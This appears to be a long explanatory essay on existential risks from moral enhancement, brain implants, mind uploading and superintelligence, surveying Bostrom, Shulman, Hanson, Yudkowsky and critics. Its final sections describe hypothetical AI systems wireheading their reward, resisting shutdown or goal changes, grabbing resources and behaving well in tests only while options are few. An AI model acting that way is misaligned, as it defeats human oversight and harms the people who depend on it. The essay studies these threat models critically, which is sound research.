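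Even ordinary moral enhancement may need an authority of this kind. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that people planning mass murder are unlikely to volunteer for it, and the table above shows how little protection partial success would give. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu concluded that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory". Torres argues that governments should either make it compulsory or not offer it. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, prefer to leave the choice to individuals. That is politically safer, but it would miss most of the people who worry Persson and Savulescu.

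Extinction through a hidden medical defect is very unlikely because some people would remain untreated, but compulsory treatment would remove that safeguard. If the treatment had a moral defect, nobody would be left to notice it. A ruler could also count obedience among the virtues, and a population that had become more trusting and less aggressive would find it harder to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), warns that turning to world government to control catastrophic risks could bring about totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

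### Brain implants and lasting tyranny

A ruler with access to people's brains would not need to persuade them that obedience is good. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, past totalitarian regimes fell to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, could remove the threat of internal resistance. Caplan had already suggested that brain scanning might help dictators find their opponents, and Rafferty adds that implants could also control them.

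Rafferty argues that implants reading brain activity could reveal disloyalty a careful official never expresses. Implants that stimulate the brain could cause pain whenever someone considered resisting, create affection for the leader, or prevent anger at the state. Software could do this continuously to a whole population. Rafferty therefore treats implants as a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

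For a regime to keep power through brain implants, nearly everyone would also need to have one, including the soldiers and officials on whom the regime depends. The devices would have to be far more precise than they are now, and the regime would need access to them. It would also need to have no powerful foreign enemies, since controlling its citizens would not prevent an invasion. A government able to force brain surgery on a whole population would already have enormous power, so implants are more likely to prolong a tyranny than to create one. The exception is a society in which most people have adopted implants voluntarily, for convenience or to compete at work, before a dictator takes over.

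Current implants are very far from this. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin what it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough for a company to seek permission to sell it. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, may be eligible, and that Neuralink has worked with just over 30 participants so far. A surgeon places the device in the skull, and a robot inserts thin electrode threads into the brain. The first participant with ALS has typed and communicated using only his brain signals.

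Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials in which paralysed people try to control a computer and a robotic arm, and in which people with severe speech impairments try to communicate through words decoded from their thoughts. The speech trials come closest to mind-reading, but their participants want their words decoded, and finding a political opinion that someone is trying to hide would be a different task. Rafferty cites laboratory work in which devices distinguished positive from negative emotions and detected that people recognised objects they could not consciously remember seeing, but neither result amounts to reading an attitude towards a government.

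Stimulation is older and in some ways closer to what a dictator would need. Doctors already use electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and chronic pain, and Rafferty cites experiments from the 1960s in which stimulation produced emotions. These treatments are not precise enough to make someone love a particular leader. Punishment would require much less precision, because a regime could watch its citizens with ordinary cameras and use the implant only to cause pain. A ban on reading thoughts would not prevent that. A right to refuse an implant, or to have it switched off, would protect against both uses as long as the government respected it.

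## Uploaded minds and the loss of what people value through competition

Uploading would replace a living brain with a computer program, and whoever controlled the computer could copy, edit, pause or delete the person. Uploads that controlled their own hardware could also copy themselves. Most of the failures researchers fear from uploading would come from these abilities, and some could happen even if every upload were an accurate copy of a decent person.

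### How uploading would work

Bostrom's procedure of scanning a brain, reconstructing its network and running the result leaves out something that researchers now think they would need, a record of the living brain at work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a longer sequence:

1. Record the activity of individual neurons while the animal or person is alive.
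2. After death, preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under a microscope.
3. Use software to trace every neuron through the images, and have people correct its mistakes.
4. Write equations for each neuron, and adjust them until the activity of the whole network matches the recordings.
5. Connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

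The recordings matter because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Slicing destroys the brain, so nobody could go back if the copy turned out badly.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. They call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer would recall the event or say that it didn't remember it.

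### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected an existing model of that brain to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists many limitations. Learning and hormones are largely missing, the team chose by hand how strongly certain neurons affect the body, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies control the legs.

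The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton used a neural network based on a worm's wiring to control a simulated fly body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, since a network based on a different animal can produce it after some training. By September, programmers had put versions of the fly brain into Minecraft and Doom. Pinheiro (2026) says in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that this is not mind uploading.

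The largest attempt so far to simulate a human brain is a 2024 project by researchers at Fudan University in China. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the simulation included all 86 billion neurons and used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of connections.

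The main obstacle is a lack of data. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The most anyone has recorded is about half of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, for a few minutes. Mapping has advanced faster. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million, and at that rate a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

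Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) are more doubtful. They say detailed emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive, though AI could speed up the research.

### An upload that takes over

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, one upload improves its own intelligence until it can impose its preferences on everyone else. To do this, it must find improvements quickly, have enough hardware to use them, and stay ahead of other uploads and AI systems.

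Hardware would limit the first uploads. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain, even with the simplest model of each neuron, would need about 20,000 GPUs and would still run slowly. Such an upload could not hide on a stolen laptop, and each copy would need its own data centre.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If it came after decades more hardware progress, the first upload might be able to run at great speed or make thousands of copies of itself at once. This reason for hurrying weakens as computers improve, because emulation can no longer arrive while processors are slow.

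Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. Presumably many people would already be uploads by the time anyone learned how to improve one, so no single upload would have a long lead. They connect the danger to computer security too. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft. Otherwise, an upload or a hostile government could seize the hardware it needed, and publishing the software openly might increase the danger.

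Improvements would also be hard to find. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most alterations to an emulated brain to cause mental impairment or illness. An upload could find the rare improvements by testing changes on copies of itself and deleting the copies in which they failed, but few people would agree to be deleted this way. An upload whose copies did agree would have a great advantage.

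### Groups of identical copies

Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some people might accept deletion because they think they survive as long as a very similar copy does. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

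Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward, so its workers would never be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on a million copies and keep only the best result. In a competitive market, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid ordinary uploads for the hardware they needed to stay alive.

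The same method would produce loyal police officers and soldiers. People's values change with experience, but a government could replace each officer with a fresh copy before that happened. Shulman imagines one such copy watching each of the other residents. A dictator with this force would not need to put brain implants in the population or fear a mutiny, and the copies would not have to be more intelligent than humans.

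Threats of retaliation would also do less to deter a superorganism from starting a war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could restore the dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware.

Shulman also sees a benefit in copied minds, which might make it possible to enforce treaties on dangerous technology. Two rival states could staff joint inspection teams with copies whose loyalties each side had tested, and reset the copies regularly so that they could not carry secrets home. The copies could protect either a democratic constitution or a tyranny, depending on whose mind the government copied and what orders it gave.

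### Partial results that speed up AI

Emulation research could cause a disaster without producing an upload. If neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns so efficiently, AI developers could build the same principle into a machine without copying anybody's memories or values. The research would then have helped to create powerful minds that lack the human motives researchers had hoped uploads would have.

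Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Sandberg considered the danger that emulation research could advance AI, and concluded that it may not help much. Emulation depends more on better tools for scanning and reconstruction than on understanding the brain's algorithms, because a team can copy a circuit without knowing why it works. But recordings and wiring diagrams also help other scientists learn why circuits work, so emulation research may not stay separate from AI research.

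Emulation also appealed to people worried about AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Shulman on the idea that uploads might help build safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They did not regard a world of uploads as stable. Schons also began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but has become less certain that it will help because AI is developing so quickly.

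The rapid progress of AI also makes the original worry less pressing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. These researchers would need remarkable findings to make much difference to an AI industry that is already advancing without them.

### An undetected loss of consciousness

An upload might speak and behave exactly like the original person but feel nothing. Asking it would not help. A faithful emulation reproduces the processes that lead a person to say "I am conscious", so it would give that answer whether or not it was true. Let C be the claim that the upload is conscious, and R the observation that it talks and behaves just as the person did. If R is equally likely either way, then

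P(R|C) = P(R|not C), and so P(C|R) = P(C)

The observation does not change the probability that the upload is conscious. Examining the upload's internal activity would not settle the question either, because an emulation also matches the original brain's activity, down to the level of detail its makers have chosen.

We would therefore need a theory of consciousness. If consciousness depends only on the pattern of activity in the brain, a sufficiently accurate emulation is conscious. If it depends on some property of living tissue, a program that simulates the tissue may not be conscious, just as a simulated storm does not make the computer wet. Bostrom counts uploading as successful only if consciousness survives, but this definition does not provide a way to check whether it has. Schons hopes that brain models will help scientists find out how the firing of neurons is related to consciousness.

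Even if a computer can be conscious, a particular upload might not be. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include hormones, individual proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons. Engineers would presumably add details until the emulation behaved correctly, and would have no reason to include one that affected only experience.

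The conditions that make extinction through a genetic defect so unlikely offer less protection against extinction through uploading. If no program can be conscious, every upload has the same defect. No examination can reveal it, and uploading can't be reversed if the scan destroys the brain. Almost everyone would still have to upload before humanity disappeared in this way. People who kept their brains would survive, but they would see only uploads that seemed happy and recommended the procedure.

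The opposite mistake would also be terrible. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make Emma safe, the company deceives her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memory and alters her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years but less than two calendar years. Experts have good evidence that Emma is conscious, but most people ignore it. Bradley and Saad do not predict that this will happen, but they argue that the usual methods of making an AI system safe would be deeply wrong if applied to a mind like hers.

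### The mindless outsourcers and the world without fun

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how people could lose what they value even if uploading preserved consciousness and nobody seized power. He argues against the "Panglossian" belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now.

In the first scenario, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic and buys the service from a specialist company. It then hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make decisions about its personal life. Each purchase saves money, so uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors.

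The economy might eventually consist of modules trading with each other, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to corporations, which are highly complex but matter only because of the people they serve, except that these modules would have nobody left to serve.

Bostrom admits that modules might work well only in bundles about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also assumes that the separate modules would not be conscious, and nobody knows whether that is true.

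In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship disappear because they aren't profitable. Their lives might consist of repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

### Why competition could lead there

The argument behind both scenarios goes roughly as follows:

1. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be adults from the start.
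2. If nothing limited copying, the population would grow faster than the economy.
3. Average income would then fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind.
4. Uploads that spent resources on unproductive activities, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would have less left for making copies or buying hardware.
5. So uploads without hobbies would make up a growing share of the population.
6. Nothing guarantees that the activities and experiences people value would be productive in that economy.
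7. So those activities and experiences might dwindle or disappear.

The first three steps revive the theory of the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep workers poor. But incomes have risen over the past two centuries. According to Bostrom, this is because humans reproduce slowly and most people don't want as many children as possible. If they did, many more men would donate to sperm banks.

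Uploading would remove the first obstacle immediately and the second soon afterwards. If only one upload in a million wanted to make as many copies of itself as it could, and its copies doubled every week, there would be more than a million of them after 20 weeks. If the whole population doubled every week while the economy doubled every four weeks, average income would fall to an eighth of its starting level in four weeks and to 1/512 in twelve. No welfare programme could keep up. Settling space wouldn't be enough either, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources more slowly than unlimited doubling adds people.

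The sixth step is the least certain. Sotala supports it in *Technology will destroy human nature* with an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman gave strands of viral RNA the raw materials they needed to reproduce, and repeatedly moved some of the new strands to a fresh dish. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, so after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220 and had lost everything a virus needs outside a laboratory.

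The experiment shows how quickly selection can discard a trait that has become useless, but not which human traits would become useless. Uploads would have to earn their living by doing complicated work, whereas Spiegelman's RNA was given everything it needed.

### Shrinking in share and dying out

Small differences in growth are enough for the fifth step. Suppose that hobbyists start with 99% of all resources, which grow by 2% in each period. Uploads that only work start with 1%, which grows by 3%. After t periods, the hobbyists' share is

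99 × 1.02ᵗ / (99 × 1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

The table shows what this means in a world where total resources can keep growing and in one with room for only 100 billion minds. The second case assumes that all minds need the same resources and that crowding reduces both groups in the same proportion.

| Periods | Hobbyists' share | Hobbyists' resources if the total can grow (start = 1) | Number of hobbyists if there is room for 100 billion minds |
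|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 99 billion |
| 100 | 97% | 7 | 97 billion |
| 500 | 43% | 20,000 | 43 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 400 million | 570 million |
| 3,000 | 0.000000002% | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 |

The workers overtake the hobbyists after about 470 periods, which is 470 years if a period is a year and nine years if it is a week. As long as total resources can grow, the hobbyists become enormously richer even as their share shrinks to almost nothing. If room is fixed, the same difference in growth nearly wipes them out.

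No economy can grow by a factor of 6 × 10²⁵, so growth must end. What happens to the hobbyists then depends largely on who owns the hardware. Hobbyists who own enough of it can keep running as long as nobody takes it from them, but those who rent have to match what the workers are willing to bid.

Bostrom thinks that even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because the workers would consume matter and energy that hobbyists could have put to better use. This follows if we measure the outcome against the best possible future. Someone who mainly wanted the existing hobbyists to live well might be satisfied with a small but secure share.

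### The singleton and its own danger

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent these outcomes. The first is to stop purely productive minds from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still change people unpredictably. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to multiply, and there is no decent way to remove them.

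The second option is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds with varied interests, so that hobbyists could compete. But a country that did this would grow more slowly than a neighbour that didn't, and by the same arithmetic as in the table, the neighbour would eventually dominate. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no outside competitors.

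A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. It could allow many ways of life, and it would not have to ban purely productive minds, many of which might be useful, as long as it kept them from taking over the resources that others needed.

Bostrom acknowledges the new danger that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. The remedy requires a singleton, a government that no rival or internal movement can defeat. If that government chose the wrong traits to protect, or protected only its own supporters, nobody could correct it. Shulman's loyal copies would make a singleton easier to establish, whatever its aims. Sotala doubts that any such effort would succeed and expects humanity to vanish eventually.

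Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the time available. Competition over centuries would leave time for less drastic measures, such as treaties that limit copying, but competition among uploads that double every week would not. Once colonists had spread through space, it might also be too late to bring them under one authority. Bostrom does not claim that the bad outcome is the default, and he treats what to do now as a separate question.

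### Hanson's more favourable picture

The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied the economics of uploads in more detail than anyone else, agrees with much of the argument. In Shulman's summary of the economics, the economy might double every few weeks or faster, while wages for most jobs would fall below what a biological human needs to live. Hanson disagrees about how bad this would be.

*Superintelligence 18*, an entry in an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, quotes Hanson's comparison of people who reject the uploads' way of life to parents who disown their children. Foragers despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial society. Hanson advises us to look at the uploads' lives from their point of view, and find out what they enjoy and take pride in, before we reject their way of life. Their world might contain "far more creatures who consider their lives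 worth living". He accepts that some people may still reject it.

Poverty would also mean something different to an upload. One participant in the discussion points out that a poor upload need not feel hunger, cold or illness, and could live in surroundings we would think luxurious. Another replies that this would last only as long as the luxury did not distract anyone from work. Virtual comforts might cost very little, but in the table a difference of one percentage point in growth was enough, and a smaller difference would have the same effect more slowly.

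Hanson's picture is a good answer to the claim that a world of hard-working uploads must be miserable, but it is less reassuring about what the uploads would have lost. Competition would favour minds that liked their work, so their contentment would not show that they had kept everything we had reason to value. Hanson's picture also doesn't help us assess the outsourcers, who have no point of view and so can be neither content nor miserable.

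### Property rights and useful pleasures

If the law protected property, hobbyists could live on what they owned however productive everyone else became. According to the reading-group entry, biological humans would do quite well in an upload economy if they had some investments, did not lose them to theft or fraud, and did not multiply too quickly. This is plausible for a few generations.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that hobbyists would last. Immensely powerful competitors might steal their property or get the law changed. Hobbyists might change their values, or their descendants might not share them. And if everyone wants hobbyists to exist in the distant future but no one person's contribution makes a noticeable difference, each person may leave the expense to others. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not protect unclaimed resources in space, which the fastest colonists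 would take.

One participant in the reading group suggests giving each family of copies a single vote and a single basic income, however many members it has. Copying would then bring no extra political power, and each family would have to support its own members. Another participant objects that someone would have to enforce this everywhere, which would again require a singleton.

The activities that people value might also remain useful in competition. Many animals use up energy or resources on displays that prove they are healthy or strong, and human music and humour may have evolved partly for this purpose. Uploads might need such displays too. Bostrom replies that much display is connected with sexual reproduction, which uploads would not need, and that an auditor could inspect a mind using fewer resources than the mind would need to write a poem. Some displays have little value anyway.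 Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

He shows only that we cannot count on happiness or consciousness being useful. Happy workers may work harder, and consciousness may be inseparable from the kind of thinking that difficult jobs require. His argument is enough to refute the Panglossian view, but far from enough to show that the empty society is likely.

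### If superintelligent AI comes first

Every scenario in which uploads dominate the economy assumes that no AI can do the same work better. Bradley and Saad contrast the impressive progress of AI companies with the modest progress of brain emulation. If AI surpasses humans first, an upload that improved itself would face competitors that were already ahead, and employers would have little reason to hire uploads. A superintelligent AI might make uploading possible much sooner, but it would already have changed the world by the time people uploaded.

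The argument from competition would hold even without uploads, because AI systems can also copy themselves quickly. It could begin to apply while companies and governments are still handing decisions to these systems. The systems might never have had the experiences and pleasures that uploads would risk losing. A superintelligence powerful enough to become a singleton could end the competition, and whether the hobbyists survived would then depend on its goals.

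## Superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal

A superintelligence could do exactly what its goal specifies and still cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's 2002 catalogue, for example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator. Bostrom says its makers mistakenly promoted a subgoal to a supergoal. They presumably wanted the solution for the sake of something else, such as better engineering, and would have given up on it long before anyone died. The solution was the machine's final goal, so it had no reason to stop.

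Stories about wishes that come true too literally are ancient. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. *Superintelligence 12*, an entry in the online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), traces the idea's use for intelligent machines back to at least 1947, when the story *With Folded Hands* appeared. One participant in the group notes that genies twist wishes on purpose, whereas a machine would only be pursuing its goal.

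### Perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime

In his book, Bostrom calls an AI project's failure malignant if it causes an existential catastrophe. Most failures would be harmless by comparison, because a badly built machine usually doesn't work. A malignant failure requires the designers to get nearly everything right except the goal. Bostrom names three types of such failure.

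In a perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way that its designers did not foresee and would have rejected. An essay on the book for the IEET describes a machine whose goal is to make people smile. Its designers imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin is more efficient. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

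Infrastructure profusion means turning a large part of the reachable universe into equipment that serves the goal. Examples are the solar-system calculator and a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Another is a machine built to maximise its own reward signal, a goal that programmers could easily write. It might take control of the signal, set it to its maximum (which researchers call wireheading), and use every available resource to keep it there.

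A modest goal may not prevent this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it keeps checking them and acquires more resources to do so. Bostrom says this happens only if the machine loses nothing it values by checking. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 in 1,000, each check halves it, and the designers deduct a millionth of the value of success for every check. The tenth check would lower the chance of a mistake by slightly less than a millionth, so the machine would stop after nine. It is harder to write a deduction that covers every loss people care about.

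Bostrom also considers telling the machine to stop once it is 95% sure of success, but he objects that it might reach 95% by a method no human would have chosen. The IEET essay says it is difficult to judge how much weight such far-fetched possibilities deserve.

Mind crime is the mistreatment of conscious minds simulated inside a machine. To learn about human psychology, a superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them when it had finished. This could be a moral catastrophe, but it does not fit the definition of a malignant failure well. A participant in the reading group points out that it would not stop actual humans from living their lives and could easily happen more than once. To count as an existential catastrophe, it would have to be permanent and so extensive that it outweighed most of the good in the future.

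### The option nobody considered

Designers find perverse instantiations hard to foresee because the machine can choose from more options than they have thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who was among the first to work on the problem, calls the result an unforeseen maximum. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives a semi-formal definition. Let U be the score that the machine's goal assigns to an outcome, and V how good the outcome is by the designer's own standards. Of all the options the designer considers, π₁ has the highest expected U, and it is also good by V. Building a machine that maximises U therefore looks like an excellent idea. But the machine searches a larger set, which also contains an option π₀ such that

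E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is much lower than E[V | π₁]

Here E[U | π₀] is the expected score if the machine follows π₀. The table uses invented scores for the machine that has to produce smiles.

| Option | Did the designer consider it? | Smiles (U) | Benefit to people (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Cure diseases | Yes | 40 | 90 |
| Paralyse faces in a smile | No | 1,000 | −80 |
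| Turn all matter into microscopic smiling faces | No | 1,000,000,000 | −100 |

If only the first two options exist, the machine cures diseases, and the goal looks harmless. If the third is added, the machine chooses paralysis instead, and if the fourth is added, it chooses the microscopic faces, although no option's score has changed. If the designer then prohibited the microscopic faces, the machine would go back to paralysing people. According to Arbital, this is likely to be typical, because the next-best option is often similar to the forbidden one.

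A machine also gains options as its abilities grow. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it gets better at both as it becomes more intelligent. Eventually it is intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour, including in tests, was evidence only of how it would act with the options it had at the time.

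Experts can miss such options too. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its progress in compressing the data from its senses. A scientific law compresses many observations into a short formula, so he expected such a machine to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build a device that encrypted long, regular strings of digits so that they looked random, then revealed the key. Each key would let the machine compress a mass of seemingly random data to almost nothing. Arbital attributes the oversight to people looking for options that are normal and that they would like.

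### Goodhart's law and the fragility of value

Economists know a milder form of the problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam results may be a fair guide to how well a school teaches until its teachers spend the whole year on past papers. The measure tracked what it stood for in the situations people had observed, but the effort to raise it creates new situations in which it no longer does, and a superintelligence would make that effort far more effectively than any teacher.

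How much harm this does depends on what human values are like. Yudkowsky thinks they are complex, meaning no short description captures them. Arbital compares writing a simple goal that matches them to writing a 1,000-byte program that reproduces the text of *Hamlet*. Yudkowsky also thinks they are fragile, so a slightly wrong goal may lose nearly all the value. In a passage the IEET essay quotes, he observes that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to him. He imagines aliens who share almost all our values but are much less prone to boredom. They might devote most of their computing power to replaying one perfect experience over and over.

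A small calculation shows the assumption behind the claim that value is fragile. Suppose people care about four things, each of which receives 25 of 100 units of resources, and a machine's goal omits one of them. A weak machine can move only 12 units away from the omitted thing, leaving it with 13 and giving the others 29 each. A strong machine can move all 25. If all four things are essential, total value might be the fourth root of the product of the four amounts. If each is valuable independently of the others, total value might be the sum of the square roots of the amounts.

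| | Value left if all four are essential | Value left if they simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| Weak machine | 95% | 99% |
| Strong machine | 0% | 87% |

Leaving out part of what people value can therefore be a minor error in a weak machine and a ruinous one in a strong machine, but only if that part is essential. Consciousness probably is, since comfort and art would be worth little to beings who felt nothing. A future without sport would be poorer but still worth having. Yudkowsky's claim is convincing for some values and doubtful for others, and a designer might not know beforehand which one the goal had left out.

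### From a faulty goal to a catastrophe

A faulty goal leads to an existential catastrophe only with several further assumptions. The usual argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may build a superintelligence, and it could become too powerful for anyone to stop.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. For a wide range of final goals, it is useful to survive and to acquire resources.
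4. Humans depend on resources that the machine could use, and they might try to switch it off.
5. Designers are likely to get the goal at least slightly wrong, and under strong optimisation a small error can do enormous harm.
6. So a superintelligence could destroy or permanently disempower humanity without any hostility towards it.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. So even if some goals are irrational,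 a highly capable machine might have them.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the orthogonality thesis establishes only a theoretical possibility, and that people then use it to suggest that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easily anyone could build them. But he thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less plausible if they train the system on human writing.

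The third premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to survive, even if it does not value survival for its own sake, because it cannot make paperclips if it no longer exists. It has similar reasons to prevent changes to its goal, become more intelligent, and obtain better technology and more resources. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom conclude that a machine with almost any final goal, even solving a famous problem about prime numbers, would want to take resources that people depend on.

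The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, thinks such predictions project the psychology of domineering males onto intelligence in general. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That remark comes close to the orthogonality thesis, and the third premise does not depend on a desire to dominate. A machine could take over a power station because doing so helps it achieve some other goal.

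A better objection is that survival and resources are not equally useful to every machine. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their usefulness depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power. Bostrom himself excludes some cases, such as a machine that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces rivals as strong as itself. The premise is most plausible for a machine with enormous power and a goal that extends far into the future, since a machine whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for extra resources.

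### Whether a superintelligence would correct its own goal

A superintelligence might notice that its goal was foolish and change it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the first two premises hide this possibility by using "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do, only better. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a goal without questioning it. The conclusion does not follow if the two premises use the word in different senses.

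Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual scenarios, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it must think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't then also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

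The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the machine could have that thought but would judge it false, because it can compare goals only by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it already had. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

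Häggström leaves open whether moral realism is true, that is, whether some moral claims hold regardless of anyone's goals. If it is, and if fully understanding such a claim would motivate any mind to act on it, a superintelligence might become good by thinking. Bostrom replies that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Moral insight might not save us either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and a superintelligence might accept them.

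Häggström's reply shows that the premises can be consistent if the machine has one fixed goal and judges everything by it. AI systems need not be like that, and people may not be either, since he allows that humans may have no final goals at all. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument about superintelligence, but not the danger of giving a powerful system a bad goal. They accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

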